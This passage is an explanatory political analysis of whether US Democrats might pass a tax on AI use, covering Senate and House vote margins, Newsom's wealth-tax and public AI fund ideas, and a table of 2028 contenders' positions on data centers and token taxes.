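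Schumer puts taxes in a different part of his agenda, among the bills he wants to prepare for the next administration. These may include an overhaul of the tax system, and he wants to "tee them up" for a Democratic president in 2029. Rainey's account mentions no AI tax. Democrats could take one up in 2027 if they treat it as AI regulation, but it would wait until 2029 if they treat it as tax reform. Schumer said the party would use "every tool we have, including reconciliation", which shows that he is willing to pass bills without Republican votes, but not that he would do so for a token tax. He is retiring when his term ends in early 2029, so he will not be in the Senate to see the plan through.

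No Democratic leader appears to have promised a vote on an AI tax. The party had not fought openly over one by early December, but its proposals conflict on whether to tax tokens, receipts, electricity or shares. With 259 seats, House Democrats could lose up to 41 members who worry about being blamed for higher software prices and still pass a tax. Senate Democrats could lose only three votes.

They may also ask why they should take the risk for a bill that Trump would veto. A vote could help the party if it put Republicans on record as defending AI companies. It could also hurt Democrats from closely divided districts, whose opponents would use a vote for a tax increase against them in 2028.

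### Where the 2028 contenders stand

If Democrats leave the tax for 2029, its prospects will depend largely on whom they nominate for president. In June 2026, while considering a run, Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for a national wealth tax and a public fund with a stake in AI companies. He wanted the fund to make every American a part owner of what AI builds.

Several of Newsom's other ideas are not specific to AI but would affect fortunes made from it. Cooper reports that Newsom would stop the wealthy from avoiding tax by borrowing against their shares. An AI founder with $1 billion in stock can currently borrow $50 million, live on it and owe no income tax, because a loan is not income. Newsom also wanted new rules for inheritances.

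He would raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 35%, its level before Trump's first-term tax cut. By itself, this would do little to discourage companies from buying chips. The owner of the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier examples saves $336 million in the first year by deducting the full cost of its chips at once. At a 35% rate, the same deduction would save $560 million, although the owner would also pay more tax on later profits.

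Newsom's program is not a compute tax or a token tax, and he has not said in his published remarks whether the fund would buy its shares or take them. The program is still a change for Newsom, whom Cooper describes as a moderate on taxes. Elizabeth Warren built much of her 2020 presidential campaign around a wealth tax and struggled to gain support.

Kelly and Representative Ro Khanna of California are the only likely contenders known to have backed a tax on AI use. Kelly included one in his September bill, and Khanna cosponsored Casar's bill. Both positions are more specific than Newsom's because a tax bill has to define who pays and what is taxed.

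| Position | Possible Democratic candidates |
|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Kelly, Khanna |
| Public stake in AI companies | Newsom |
| Fewer tax breaks for data centers | Jon Ossoff, JB Pritzker |
| Data centers pay for their own power | Cory Booker, Rahm Emanuel, Chris Van Hollen |
| Pause on building data centers | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna |
| No known position on any of these | Pete Buttigieg, Kamala Harris |

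The table includes only positions that appear in bills or news reports, so a candidate may hold others. Ocasio-Cortez led the House bill for a data center moratorium. In late 2025 she and Khanna were already calling for policies to protect workers displaced by AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). A tax could pay for such policies, but it is unclear whether she wants one.

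Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building AI that humans cannot control, and whether they wanted a moratorium on data centers. About half did not respond, including Harris, Buttigieg and Newsom. Chris Murphy's office replied with a link to an essay about his trip to Silicon Valley. None endorsed halting the technology, and hardly anyone criticized Sanders for proposing it.

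These contenders avoided a question about pausing AI, but nobody appears to have asked all the contenders about a token tax, so Harris and Buttigieg may not have had to answer. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the party "overly cautious" on AI and guessed that the contenders were waiting for the midterm results before taking clearer positions.

The answers also show that the contenders felt pressure from voters angry about data centers or electricity bills. Khanna changed his mind and supported a pause on data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three states that often decide presidential elections. Pritzker turned against his state's tax breaks. Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, was more skeptical of a pause. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. He wanted the largest technology companies to pay for upgrades to the energy system. A token tax would instead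 address job losses that most voters had not yet experienced.

Republican contenders have said even less about an AI tax. Stokel-Walker lists Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the leading candidates. Vance does not appear to have taken a position on a token tax, and Rubio's and DeSantis's positions are unclear. Carlson worried that Vance might become the first major candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to support a data center moratorium, which would make the Democrats who had waited look slow.
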